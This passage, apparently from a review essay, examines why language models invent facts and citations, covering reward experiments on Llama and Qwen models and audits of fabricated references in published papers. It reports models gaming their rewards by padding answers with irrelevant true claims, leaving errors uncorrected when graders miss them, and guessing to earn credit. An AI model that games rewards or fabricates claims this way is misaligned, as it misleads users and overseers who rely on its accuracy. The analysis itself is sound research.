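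Models that describe images show a similar pattern, mentioning objects that aren't there more often late in a description. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) proposes that the context is a deeper cause than length itself. *MM-Snowball* (2026) describes conversations in which a user asks about an object that isn't in the picture and then keeps referring to it as "it". Models tend to stay consistent with the conversation even though the picture contradicts it.

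Evidence from answer length is harder to interpret. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers were longer than correct ones and varied more in length, and suggested snowballing as one possible reason. The difference could also arise because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, or because models write more when a question is hard.

Biographies and reference lists written from memory usually start with what is best known, so a fact's position is also confounded with its obscurity. The last facts in a biography of Verrick, for example, would probably be the rarest. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking for the same facts in different orders. Errors that stay at the end whichever facts are there more likely come from the generation process, while errors that move with the facts more likely come from rarity or failed recall.

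### Does word-by-word writing matter?

Kalai and colleagues would object that people also speak one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole texts determines the probability of each next word, so modeling whole texts is mathematically equivalent to modeling next words.

A model that matched its training distribution perfectly would have no exposure bias, because the text it wrote would be of the same kind as the text it learned from. He et al. similarly show that ordinary pretraining already aims to match the distribution of whole texts. Something other than exposure bias must therefore cause the first departure from that distribution, and rare facts are an obvious candidate.

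The bound does not describe how errors are distributed within a text, because the proof counts false texts, not individual falsehoods. Suppose two models each write a false biography 64% of the time, but the first usually gets one date wrong while the second invents half of the person's career. The bound applies equally to both because they have the same error rate. Explaining the difference between them requires an account of what happens after the first error.

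The proof also assumes error-free training data, so a text that has already stated a false date has zero probability, and the training distribution doesn't determine what should follow it. The theory therefore doesn't cover snowballing, in which an error already in the text leads to further errors.

Kalai and colleagues make the comparison with human speakers "ignoring computation", and grant that a particular architecture can introduce additional errors. But computation made the difference in the questions about prime numbers, where GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes once it could work through the steps before answering. The comparison also fits writers less well than speakers, because writers can revise. A lawyer who types "See Smith v." and can't think of a case can delete the words before anyone sees them, while a model that writes its answer directly has to continue from them. A model that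 reasons first can discard a citation before it begins the answer.

After post-training, incentives may determine whether a model recovers from an error. Reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch behind exposure bias because the model trains on text it has written, but the reward determines whether it learns to correct that text. In the earlier calculation, a false claim scores points whenever the grader misses it. Writing "Sorry, that case doesn't exist" reveals the error to the grader. A careless grader therefore rewards leaving the error in place, unless the rules give credit for corrections. Researchers could plant the same invented case in text by a base model and by the assistant trained from it, and compare how often each withdraws it. If the assistant does so less often, post-training has made snowballing worse.

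## What happens to fabrication when the reward is changed

If models invent facts because training rewards guessing, they should invent fewer when training no longer rewards it. The table gives each explanation's main prediction and what that explanation implies for a model trained with a penalty on false claims.

| Explanation | Main prediction | Expected effect of penalising false claims |
|---|---|---|
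| Incentives to guess | Fabrication falls when graders reward leaving out doubtful claims, even if the model knows no more than before. | Far fewer false claims, with about as many true ones |
| Rare facts | Fabrication follows how often facts appear in the training data. | The model may stop writing about rare facts, but it can't start getting them right. |
| Failures of recall | Fabrication clusters on familiar names with unknown details. | False claims fall only as far as the model can tell what it knows. |
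| Earlier text | Fabrication rises after a first error. | False claims fall most if the model learns to stop or correct itself. |

All four explanations can be true of one error. Suppose a model writes that Hanna Verrick, the invented hydrologist, finished her doctorate in 2009. The right year may have appeared only once in the training data. The model recognised her name, which suppressed its default refusal. It had already written "She completed her doctorate in", a phrase usually followed by a year. Nobody who graded its answers in post-training looked up such years. Changing any one of these might have prevented the error, so fixing it by changing one doesn't rule out the others as causes.

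A fix can also work without reversing the original cause, as when aspirin lowers a fever that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. If a stricter reward reduces fabrication, the old reward at least allowed it to persist, which is most of the incentive account. To show that a reward makes fabrication worse, researchers have to run the opposite experiment, rewarding completeness without checking the facts.

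A model that makes far fewer false claims may have become better at recalling facts, or it may just be saying less.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The easiest way to change an incentive is to tell the model about it. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues did this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026.

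They first asked the questions in the usual way, without saying how they would score the answers. They then added a simple precaution against hallucination. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If the answers matched, it gave the first one, and otherwise it said "I don't know".

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
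|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting each model's published net score from its accuracy, so they may be off by a point.)

The check removed more than two-thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

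Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with open rubrics, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. They expressed each penalty as the equivalent credit for abstaining. This time, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it sounds. Abstaining has no benefit there, so the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. The procedure that lost under ordinary scoring was therefore slightly different from the one that won under the open rubric.

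A smaller comparison in the same paper gives better evidence about why models guess. Asked in the usual way, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When the questions came with a note that only correct answers would earn credit and an instruction to guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. About one in ten of the extra answers was right. The weights were the same in both runs, so nearly all of the difference between the 21% and 77% error rates came from how readily the model guessed.

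But willingness to guess is only part of the problem. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four larger models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the rubric made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Either they were too sure of their answers or they didn't act on their doubts, and a better-designed penalty in the prompt fixes neither problem.

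The experiment changed the prompts and scoring but not the training. It shows that existing models respond to a stated penalty and that a developer's choice of metric can favour or disfavour a safeguard. It doesn't show that developers have rejected safeguards because of their metrics, or that a model trained under penalties would fabricate less when the prompt doesn't mention them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

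All the questions were also short. The same check would be harder to apply to a list of cases, because two good lists on negligence could have few cases in common.

### Rewarding true claims in long answers

For long answers, the evidence comes from experiments that retrain small open models with different rewards. Chen and colleagues at Meta retrained Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, its answers on six benchmarks contained an average of 23.5 claims that a web search supported and 22.1 that it didn't. After training, the average number of supported claims rose to 29.0, and the number of unsupported claims fell by about half, to 10.8.

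The reward for this model combined precision with a judgement of whether the answer was better than the original model's. The general formula also has a term for detail, but its weight was zero for the main reported model. Rewarding precision alone also increased the number of supported claims, to 30.0. This is surprising because the paper also reports that rewarding only factuality led to much shorter answers.

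One possible reason is that their formula divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, while one with nine true claims scores 0.9 and one with 49 scores 0.98. Adding one to the total removes most of the incentive to give a one-sentence answer.

The model learned another shortcut, which was to include true statements that had little to do with the question. Under the precision reward, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time because some of the facts were irrelevant. Adding a small reward for detail raised the number of supported claims to 38.3, but the extra claims were irrelevant generalities, and this win rate fell to 36.9%. When the reward included a judgement of overall quality, the win rate was 54.4%.

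*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns of the same problem. If developers penalise the share of claims that are false, a model can lower that share by adding true but useless statements, without removing the false ones.

It is unclear how much of the improvement at Meta came from incentives. The original model answered directly, while the trained one wrote out its reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning improves recall, so it may account for some of the added true claims. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the model could answer more questions correctly after training than before. They also relied on automatic checking throughout, because human checking would have cost an estimated $4 per answer.

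### One falsehood and the answer scores nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, came closer to separating knowledge from willingness to guess. They trained the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on requests from real conversations with chatbots. The reward was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1.

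On short questions, the results closely match the first row of the table of predictions. When Qwen3-8B could decline to answer, training reduced its wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, from 71.2% to 26.8%. Its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, which suggests that training made it guess much less without much changing its knowledge.

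Long answers changed in a similar way. Training reduced the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims that disappeared were therefore false. This is the best evidence here that a changed reward can teach a model to omit claims as a careful writer would.

As in the earlier example of the 20-claim biography, an all-or-nothing reward should push a model to write very little. A second term in the training objective prevented this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In another run with a weaker penalty, the model did learn to give brief, uninformative answers. The result therefore depends on the balance between the reward, which favours saying little, and the penalty, which favours the model's original long answers.

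Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained the same models with a more conventional reward, in which a language model rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10. The share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, and in Qwen3-4B's from 66.2% to 68.1%. On short questions, both models' error rates fell slightly. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

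These changes are small and, on their own, weak evidence. But they are in the direction that the broad version of the incentive account predicts, and they appear only in long answers, where a false detail can pass for thoroughness.

### Paying for completeness

The clearest test of that version is *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of one model and varied only the reward. One reward required every sentence in the answer to be supported by either a supplied document or general knowledge. Another was given for covering the points on a checklist written for each question, regardless of support. A rater who notices what is missing but never looks anything up would reward answers in roughly the same way.

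The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four sets of requests.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and a small reward for relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |

Rewarding only completeness more than doubled the number of claims and halved the share of fully supported answers. In the study's second model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the number of claims also rose, from 19.4 to 34.5, and the share of fully supported answers fell from 21% to 15%.

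An answer with 36 claims has more chances to go wrong than one with 16, so this is weaker support for the broad version than it looks. If errors were independent, an original answer with 16 claims and a 21% chance of being fully supported would have an error rate of about 9% per claim. The same calculation for the checklist reward gives about 6%. This is crude, since errors aren't independent and the averages combine easy and hard requests, but it suggests that the checklist reward made the model say much more without making each statement less reliable.

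Rewarding completeness may increase fabrication by eliciting more text than the model can support, without making the model more likely to bluff about any one fact. This distinction affects what we can conclude from the experiment about causes. It matters less to a reader, because a brief with two invented cases out of 20 is no safer than a brief with one out of ten.

The same arithmetic makes the results of the reward for support less impressive. In the Llama model, that reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 51% and cut the number of claims from 19.4 to 8.6. Shortening the original answers to 8.6 claims, with no change in the error rate, would have raised the share to about 50%, so nearly all the improvement could come from making fewer claims. For Qwen3-4B, shortening alone would have brought the share to about 32%, while Wang and colleagues measured 41%.

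A model can learn to be more accurate at nearly the same length if the reward specifies what the answer has to include. When the Llama model's reward was half for support and half for the checklist, 50% of its answers were fully supported, and they still averaged 17.3 claims, so shortening can't explain the result.

None of the rewards much improved biographies written from memory. After training for support, the Llama model shortened its biographies from about 13 claims to 5, but only 4% to 9% of the biographies were fully supported, depending on the judge. Qwen3-4B's share ended below 1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the models know about the biographies' subjects, which training on other requests doesn't change.

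That fits the rare-facts account, except that a model short of facts could have declined to answer. In early runs, the Llama model had learned within a few steps that very short answers were the safest, so the researchers gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge, which presumably would have included "I don't know." The biographies therefore show what happens when a model lacks the facts and the reward penalizes declining to answer, as it also does for an assistant whose raters dislike refusals.

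### A replication that found less

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the gains. Luo, Peng and colleagues trained several models for *Only Say What You Know* (2026) with their own versions of both rewards, one based on the share of supported claims and the other all-or-nothing. They scored long answers on a scale up to 100 that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

For Llama 3.1 8B, either reward raised the average score from 61.5 to about 68. Qwen3-8B originally scored 65.6, and the two rewards gave 65.2 and 65.8. Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower with either reward, and Qwen3-14B gained 1 or 2 points.

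Luo and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the original one, in which biographies lost most of their false claims and kept their true ones. That change should have raised the combined score noticeably, but Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 on biographies before training with the all-or-nothing reward and 40.1 after. Their training requests and settings may have differed in important ways, especially since the original result depended on how strongly the objective tied the model to its old behaviour. Until someone explains the difference, the original figures for Qwen3-8B show what this kind of reward can achieve but are a poor guide to its usual effect.

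Luo and colleagues had more success with a method that uses no reward. They checked each step of a model's reasoning against the web and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to keep only what the reliable steps supported. Finally, they trained the model to imitate the whole sequence, including the labels, so it would learn to judge its own reasoning and leave out the doubtful parts.

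Qwen3-8B's average score rose to 69.1, and Llama's to 71.8. For the three Qwen models with length measurements, the final answers were 56% to 63% shorter, while the reasoning was only 3% to 13% shorter.

In a further test, the researchers changed some of the labels after the model had written its reasoning. Answers got longer when unreliable steps were marked as reliable and shorter when reliable steps were marked as unreliable, so the labels affect what the model includes. This is some of the best evidence that a model can decide item by item what to leave out, as it would need to when the tenth case in a brief is doubtful. It also supports the recall account, because part of the problem seems to be that models don't ordinarily use what they could work out about their own reliability.

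The method doesn't settle whether incentives to guess explain fabrication. The training examples showed the model how to omit claims, so it didn't have to discover omission through the reward.

### From short questions to long text

Answers to short questions are much easier to grade than long answers. If a model that learned to say "I don't know" to short questions also learned to leave doubtful details out of long answers, the incentive account would extend to briefs and biographies with little further argument, and developers could fix both problems by training on short questions.

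There is modest but direct evidence that training on short questions with a binary reward can make a model more overconfident on other tasks. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model on questions that required combining several passages, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model became more overconfident on six other sets of questions, where the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

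They then had the model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, with each answer, and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Among the passage questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the ordinary reward, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On the other six sets, the gap fell to 0.21.

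This reward makes guesses honest but doesn't discourage them. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

A model that is 30% sure of an answer and reports that confidence has an expected score of 0.09 points, compared with zero for not answering. It should therefore still give the answer, with a warning. That may be enough for a user asking about a birthday. In a legal brief, "*Smith v. Jones* (30% confident)" is better than an invented citation with no warning, but no lawyer would want to file it.

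Damani and colleagues found that better calibration can spread from one kind of question to another, but they tested only short answers and mathematics, so their results don't show whether it also spreads to long text. There are reasons to doubt that it would. Nguyen and colleagues found that whether a model declines a question is mostly settled before the first token. A long answer, however, involves a new decision for every detail. In Miao and Kearns's smallest model, improvement on direct prompts didn't carry over to free-written biographies.

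On long answers, the abstention methods that Luo and colleagues used for comparison lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 65.6 to 30.2 and Llama's from 61.5 to 24.2, because the models often refused the whole request. The score counts true claims as well as precision, so refusals lower it sharply, and these figures don't show how many false claims remained. But the results suggest that a model can learn to refuse a request without learning to leave doubtful claims out of an answer.

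Learning can also fail to carry over from long answers to short ones. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for the share of supported claims, its hallucination rate fell by 19 percentage points in long answers but by only 6 or 7 on short questions. This is probably because "I don't know" contains no claims to support, so the reward did not encourage that answer. In Qwen3-8B, the two rates fell by similar amounts, 21 and 18 points.

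None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would be to train a model only on short questions with a penalty for errors and then count the false claims in its long answers. Without that test, a good score on a benchmark like SimpleQA, even one that penalises wrong answers, is weak evidence of whether a model will invent a tenth case for a legal brief, because the benchmark doesn't test whether the model would list only nine.

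### Whether the grader can see the invention

The training experiments mostly counted false claims in biographies and general factual answers, and didn't count nonexistent articles or court cases. Whether their results extend to fabricated citations depends on what the graders could detect.

Fabrication is easiest to detect when the grader has all the relevant facts. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about a long record of a user's behaviour after reading only a compressed version of it. A reward model compared each answer with the full record and penalised both omissions and inventions. The share of answers with fabrications fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. The share of fully correct answers also rose, from 56% to 90%, so the model seems to have become both more cautious and better at reading the compressed record. No comparable check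 is available for a model writing from memory, because no grader has a full record of the world.

The all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues is likely to miss invented works because their checker looks for contradictions. Hardly any web page states that Hanna Verrick did *not* write "Flood Memory in Gravel Beds", so a reference to it contradicts nothing. The researchers also collected the web pages before training, by searching for a reference answer to each request, so they don't search for the title that the model invents. In the earlier calculation of when a doubtful claim raises the expected reward, the chance of catching this kind of falsehood is therefore close to zero.

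The method used by Chen and colleagues at Meta should do better, because it gives credit only for claims that a web search supports. The search would normally find no support for an invented article, as long as the software treats the reference as a claim. It might also find no support for a real but obscure article, and the model would then learn to cite only well-known work.

Researchers could use this difference to test the incentive account on citations inexpensively, since both teams have published their training code. They could train the same model with each reward, ask it for reference lists on subjects of varying obscurity, and look up every entry. If incentives sustain invented references, training that searches for each claim should remove many of them, while training that looks only for contradictions should remove few, even though it removes plenty of wrong dates. If both remove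 about the same share, the models have probably learned a general caution that doesn't depend on what the grader can detect. If neither removes many, better grading of other facts doesn't reduce invented citations, and the cause is more likely to be what the model has learned or can recall.

The researchers would also need to know which references the model could produce correctly before training, to tell whether it had stopped giving invented references or real ones. The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It measures coverage and truthfulness against facts that the original model has been shown to state correctly. For citations, such a reward would favor listing the six cases the model knows, but not adding four more to reach ten.

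## What audits of scholarly references show

Unlike the training experiments, reference audits count cited articles that don't exist, which anyone can check by looking up the titles in a database. The audits can show when models invent or omit references. But they compare existing models and prompts, so they can't show how training with a different reward would have changed that behavior.

### Ten models and three kinds of request

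In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M.Z. Naser tested ten models without search on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software extracted 69,557 references from the answers and looked each one up in three publication databases. By its count, the share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of the references counted as hallucinated in these figures are to real works. The software gave each reference up to 60 points for its title and 20 each for its authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with exactly the right title but the wrong authors and year therefore fails with 60 points. More than half of the rejected references scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 of these and classified 71 as real. The table shows how the rates for some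 of the models change if the threshold is lowered to 65.

| Model | References | Hallucinated, if 80 points are needed | Hallucinated, if 65 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

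Across all ten models, the lower threshold cuts the share from 42% to 17%.

Even the 42% is hard to reconcile with the audit's other results. The rate was 74.1% when the request was for recent advances and 55.0% when it was for the most influential papers on a topic, so an average of the two can't be 42%. The 42% probably also includes another kind of request, in which the models chose the five most relevant papers from a list that Naser supplied. Those papers were presumably real, so including them would lower the average.

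The totals fit this explanation. The number of answers implies that each model handled 606 requests to choose five papers from a list and 606 requests to recall at least eight. Meeting every request would take 3,030 chosen references and at least 4,848 recalled ones, or at least 7,878 in total. Eight of the ten models produced between 6,802 and 8,952, but GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555. If it chose five papers from every list, it recalled only about 525, which is less than one per request.

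GPT-5-mini's rate of 11.4% would then mostly measure how well it copies from a list. The software rejected 406 of its references, possibly as many as three-quarters of those it recalled. This reconstruction isn't exact. It leaves about 263 recalled references for GPT-5-nano, but the software rejected 767, so hundreds of the rejected references must have been copied.

For the incentive account, the low count is more interesting than the low rate. The instructions for recalling papers included two competing demands, "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and "List at least 8 papers." Most models gave about eight. The two GPT-5 models seem to have given few or none, and Naser suggests that post-training may have taught them to cite only when they are confident. If so, they were omitting citations or abstaining outright. But empty or badly formatted answers would produce the same count, and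 telling these explanations apart would require reading the answers themselves.

The audit recommends keeping only references that at least three models give. About 96% of these matched a real work. But several models may have given the same paper because it was on the list supplied to them, so the method could work less well for references that models give from memory.

Naser also reports that no model gave a formal citation in 3,030 answers where the user hadn't requested any, and concludes that requests induce fabrication. But the instructions for those answers said "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references," so the result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite. It also suggests that one sentence can overcome models' tendency to cite in scholarly writing, at least before they have begun the first citation. Testing whether the request itself causes fabrication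 would require asking the same questions without mentioning references at all.

### Recent and obscure works

The audit's strongest result is that all ten models did worse on recent papers than on influential ones, by between 12 and 24 percentage points. They also did worse in structural engineering (50.1%) than in AI (26.6%), whose papers are far more common on the open web. The rare-facts account predicts both results. Kalai and Vempala doubted that references are rare enough for their theorem to apply, but they made an exception for very recent ones.

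In a larger audit, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science. It compared only titles and found no good match for half of the 331,809 references that could be extracted. The unmatched share ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a small Tencent model, with GPT-5 at 51%. People checked 400 of the unmatched references and agreed with the result for 98% of them.

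Of the references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. But the model also writes the date, and it will probably give a current year to a paper it invents on a current topic. The difference may therefore reflect how models date invented papers rather than how often they fail to recall recent ones. Naser's comparison avoids this problem because he varied what the user asked for.

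Neither result rules out incentives, because graders are also less likely to catch fabrications about recent or obscure work. A model whose training data ended before 2025 could decline to list papers from that year instead of inventing them.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, the number of references per request had no consistent effect on the fabrication rate. If models fabricate references because they have run out of real ones, a larger share should be fabricated in a list of 30 than in a list of ten. The lack of a consistent increase counts against this explanation for broad fields, where a model may have learned hundreds of papers. Average fabrication rates ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in the study of digital libraries, and a longer list should raise the rate more in fields like digital libraries. Comparing list lengths within each field would be a fairer test.

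### Guesses and blends

An invented reference could be a guess, in which the model fills in each part of the reference with something typical of the field and needs no memory of any particular work. It could also be a blend of real works that the model has partly memorised, which would suggest a failure of recall.

Some fabricated references look like blends of real ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* that many false titles combined real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could come from one real title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud. Ansari describes a reference that lists nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and pages.

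Other fabricated citations look like guesses. A paper at NeurIPS 2025 cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu and colleagues found no trace of it, and every part of it is generic. In an even plainer case from Ansari's collection, the model gave the author as "Firstname Lastname", a placeholder it never replaced with a name.

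Nonexistent references also differ from real ones in the authors they name. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied nonexistent references in arXiv preprints. The names in these references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher's profile. When they did match, the researchers had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, gives an example of a reference that credits several prominent scholars in the field with a joint paper they never wrote.

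On the recall account, this pattern would arise because familiar names can switch off a model's default refusal. But the best-known names in a field are also the most likely guesses, so the pattern doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

Rao and Callison-Burch summarise earlier studies of references to real works, in which the title was the most accurate field and the DOI (a string of characters that identifies an article online) the least accurate. This fits the finding that references become more accurate as citation counts rise, because other texts repeat a paper's title when they discuss it but often leave out the DOI. The pattern is good evidence that models partly memorise real references, but weaker evidence about references to works that don't exist.

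Ansari emphasizes that all 100 invented references had several faults, but his method made this hard to avoid because he assigned each reference a main and a secondary fault. A work that doesn't exist also can't have correct page numbers, so several wrong fields may reflect a single failure.

The resemblance between false and real titles needs a baseline too, since almost any sensible title will resemble some real one. Researchers could prompt the same model to invent plausible titles and measure how closely they match real ones. If the titles in fabricated citations match no better than these deliberate inventions, there is little reason to think they came from partial recall of particular papers.

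### Asking again

Repeating a question is another way to tell memory from guesswork. In an early test of this in 2023, Agrawal, Kalai and colleagues asked six models for five "existing references" on each of 200 computing topics. A web search for the exact title found nothing for 46.8% of GPT-4's references and 59.6% of ChatGPT's.

They then gave each title back to the model that had written it and asked in three separate sessions who the authors were. The answers tended to agree for real works but often differed for invented ones. For example, a model asked about an invented survey of communication complexity named three researchers in one session and four entirely different ones in another. For GPT-4, ranking titles by how well the answers agreed would put a randomly chosen real title above a randomly chosen invented one 88% of the time. Asking directly whether the work existed did about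 as well, but both methods were less reliable in smaller models.

The author question sometimes failed to expose an invented reference. GPT-4 had invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named a real textbook's authors, those of *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model can therefore answer consistently about an invented book because it strongly associates the title with a real one.

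Agrawal and colleagues infer that the fault may lie more in how models generate text than in what they have learned. If GPT-4 could detect many of its own inventions, it had information that it didn't use when it wrote the list. The incentive account would predict something close to this for a model that nobody rewarded for checking. However, the test gives the model a finished title. If the model can recognize an invented title only once it is complete, it can't use that information to avoid writing it.

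The newer audits confirm that models repeat invented references less consistently than real ones. Xu and colleagues repeated requests and measured how consistently the same references recurred. The highest average for any model was 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invalid ones. In Naser's audit, 89% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real work, compared with 29% of those it gave only once. Copying from the supplied lists may inflate this gap.

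A model could use this by drafting a list several times and keeping the references that recur, but it would lose real works that it mentioned only once.

Results were much worse when Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, and GPT-5 was right 36% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The models recognised only 30% of the valid references, even with search switched on.

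Scores so far below chance suggest a problem with the sample or the scoring as much as with the models. Authors and reviewers had also already missed the invalid references. Repeating the author question from 2023 on current models would be more informative.

### Invented references in published papers

Published papers can't reveal a model's error rate, because people decide which of its references to use. The share of invented references in print depends on three quantities. If authors take 10% of their references from a chatbot, the chatbot invents 20% of those, and authors and reviewers miss 20% of the inventions, the published share is

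0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.4%

If authors take only 2% of their references from a chatbot that fabricates 40% of the references it gives, and they miss half of the fabricated ones, the share of fabricated references in their published papers is the same 0.4%. That share could therefore rise because of wider chatbot use or less checking, even while models improve.

The largest audits all show a rise in invented references, but their estimates of its size vary widely. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint repositories and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They measured the share of references with no match in large databases and subtracted the unmatched share from before chatbots, which reflects ordinary errors and obscure sources. This method estimates how common invented references are but doesn't identify individual ones.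 By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository mostly for the social sciences. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

In a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues reported a search of a similar biomedical collection. They found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million in papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026). The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

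Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in over three years in their *Lancet* audit. Differences in method probably explain most of this. The *Lancet* figure is almost certainly too low. As Practical Neurology notes, the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, and an article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. The audit also estimated that 91% of its detections were correct, but not how many invented references it missed. Zhao's figure could be too high, because the method attributes the whole increase in unmatched references to language models. If more real works were missing from the databases, it would count them as fabricated.

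Smaller audits with manual checks also found increases. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. They found no untraceable titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 papers. *Testing Our Foundations* found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a major computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

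Chatbots don't cause all untraceable references. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references in 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences. One of these, in a 2022 paper, was to a conference talk that never took place. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% in 2020–2024 and was 1.61% in 2025. One incorrect reference appeared in 16 papers, probably because researchers copied it from each other. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible cause.

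Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete reference and couldn't, although its references regularly had extra words in the title, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. This seems to conflict with the 51% that Xu and colleagues report for GPT-5. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Xu and colleagues rejected a long title if it differed from the real one by more than a word or two. They also demanded a fixed number of references, which an ordinary user may not do.

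It is easier to establish that people fail to check references than to establish how the models behave. Of the 94 researchers in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted to pasting in references without checking them, and 76.7% of those who reviewed papers said they didn't inspect references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When biologists' preprints with such references were later published in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there. Corrections afterwards are rare; Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

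These figures bear on the broad version of the incentive account, which depends on graders seldom catching invented references. If expert reviewers seldom look up references, the raters who compare chatbot answers may not either. But raters work under different instructions, and some may have to check every source. A developer could measure how often its raters catch invented references by inserting some into the answers they see.

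Authors also filter which fabricated references reach print. An author is more likely to delete a reference credited to "Firstname Lastname" than one credited to a leading researcher, so published fabrications are probably more convincing than the average reference that a model makes up. This filtering may partly explain the prominence of the researchers they name.

### The missing experiment

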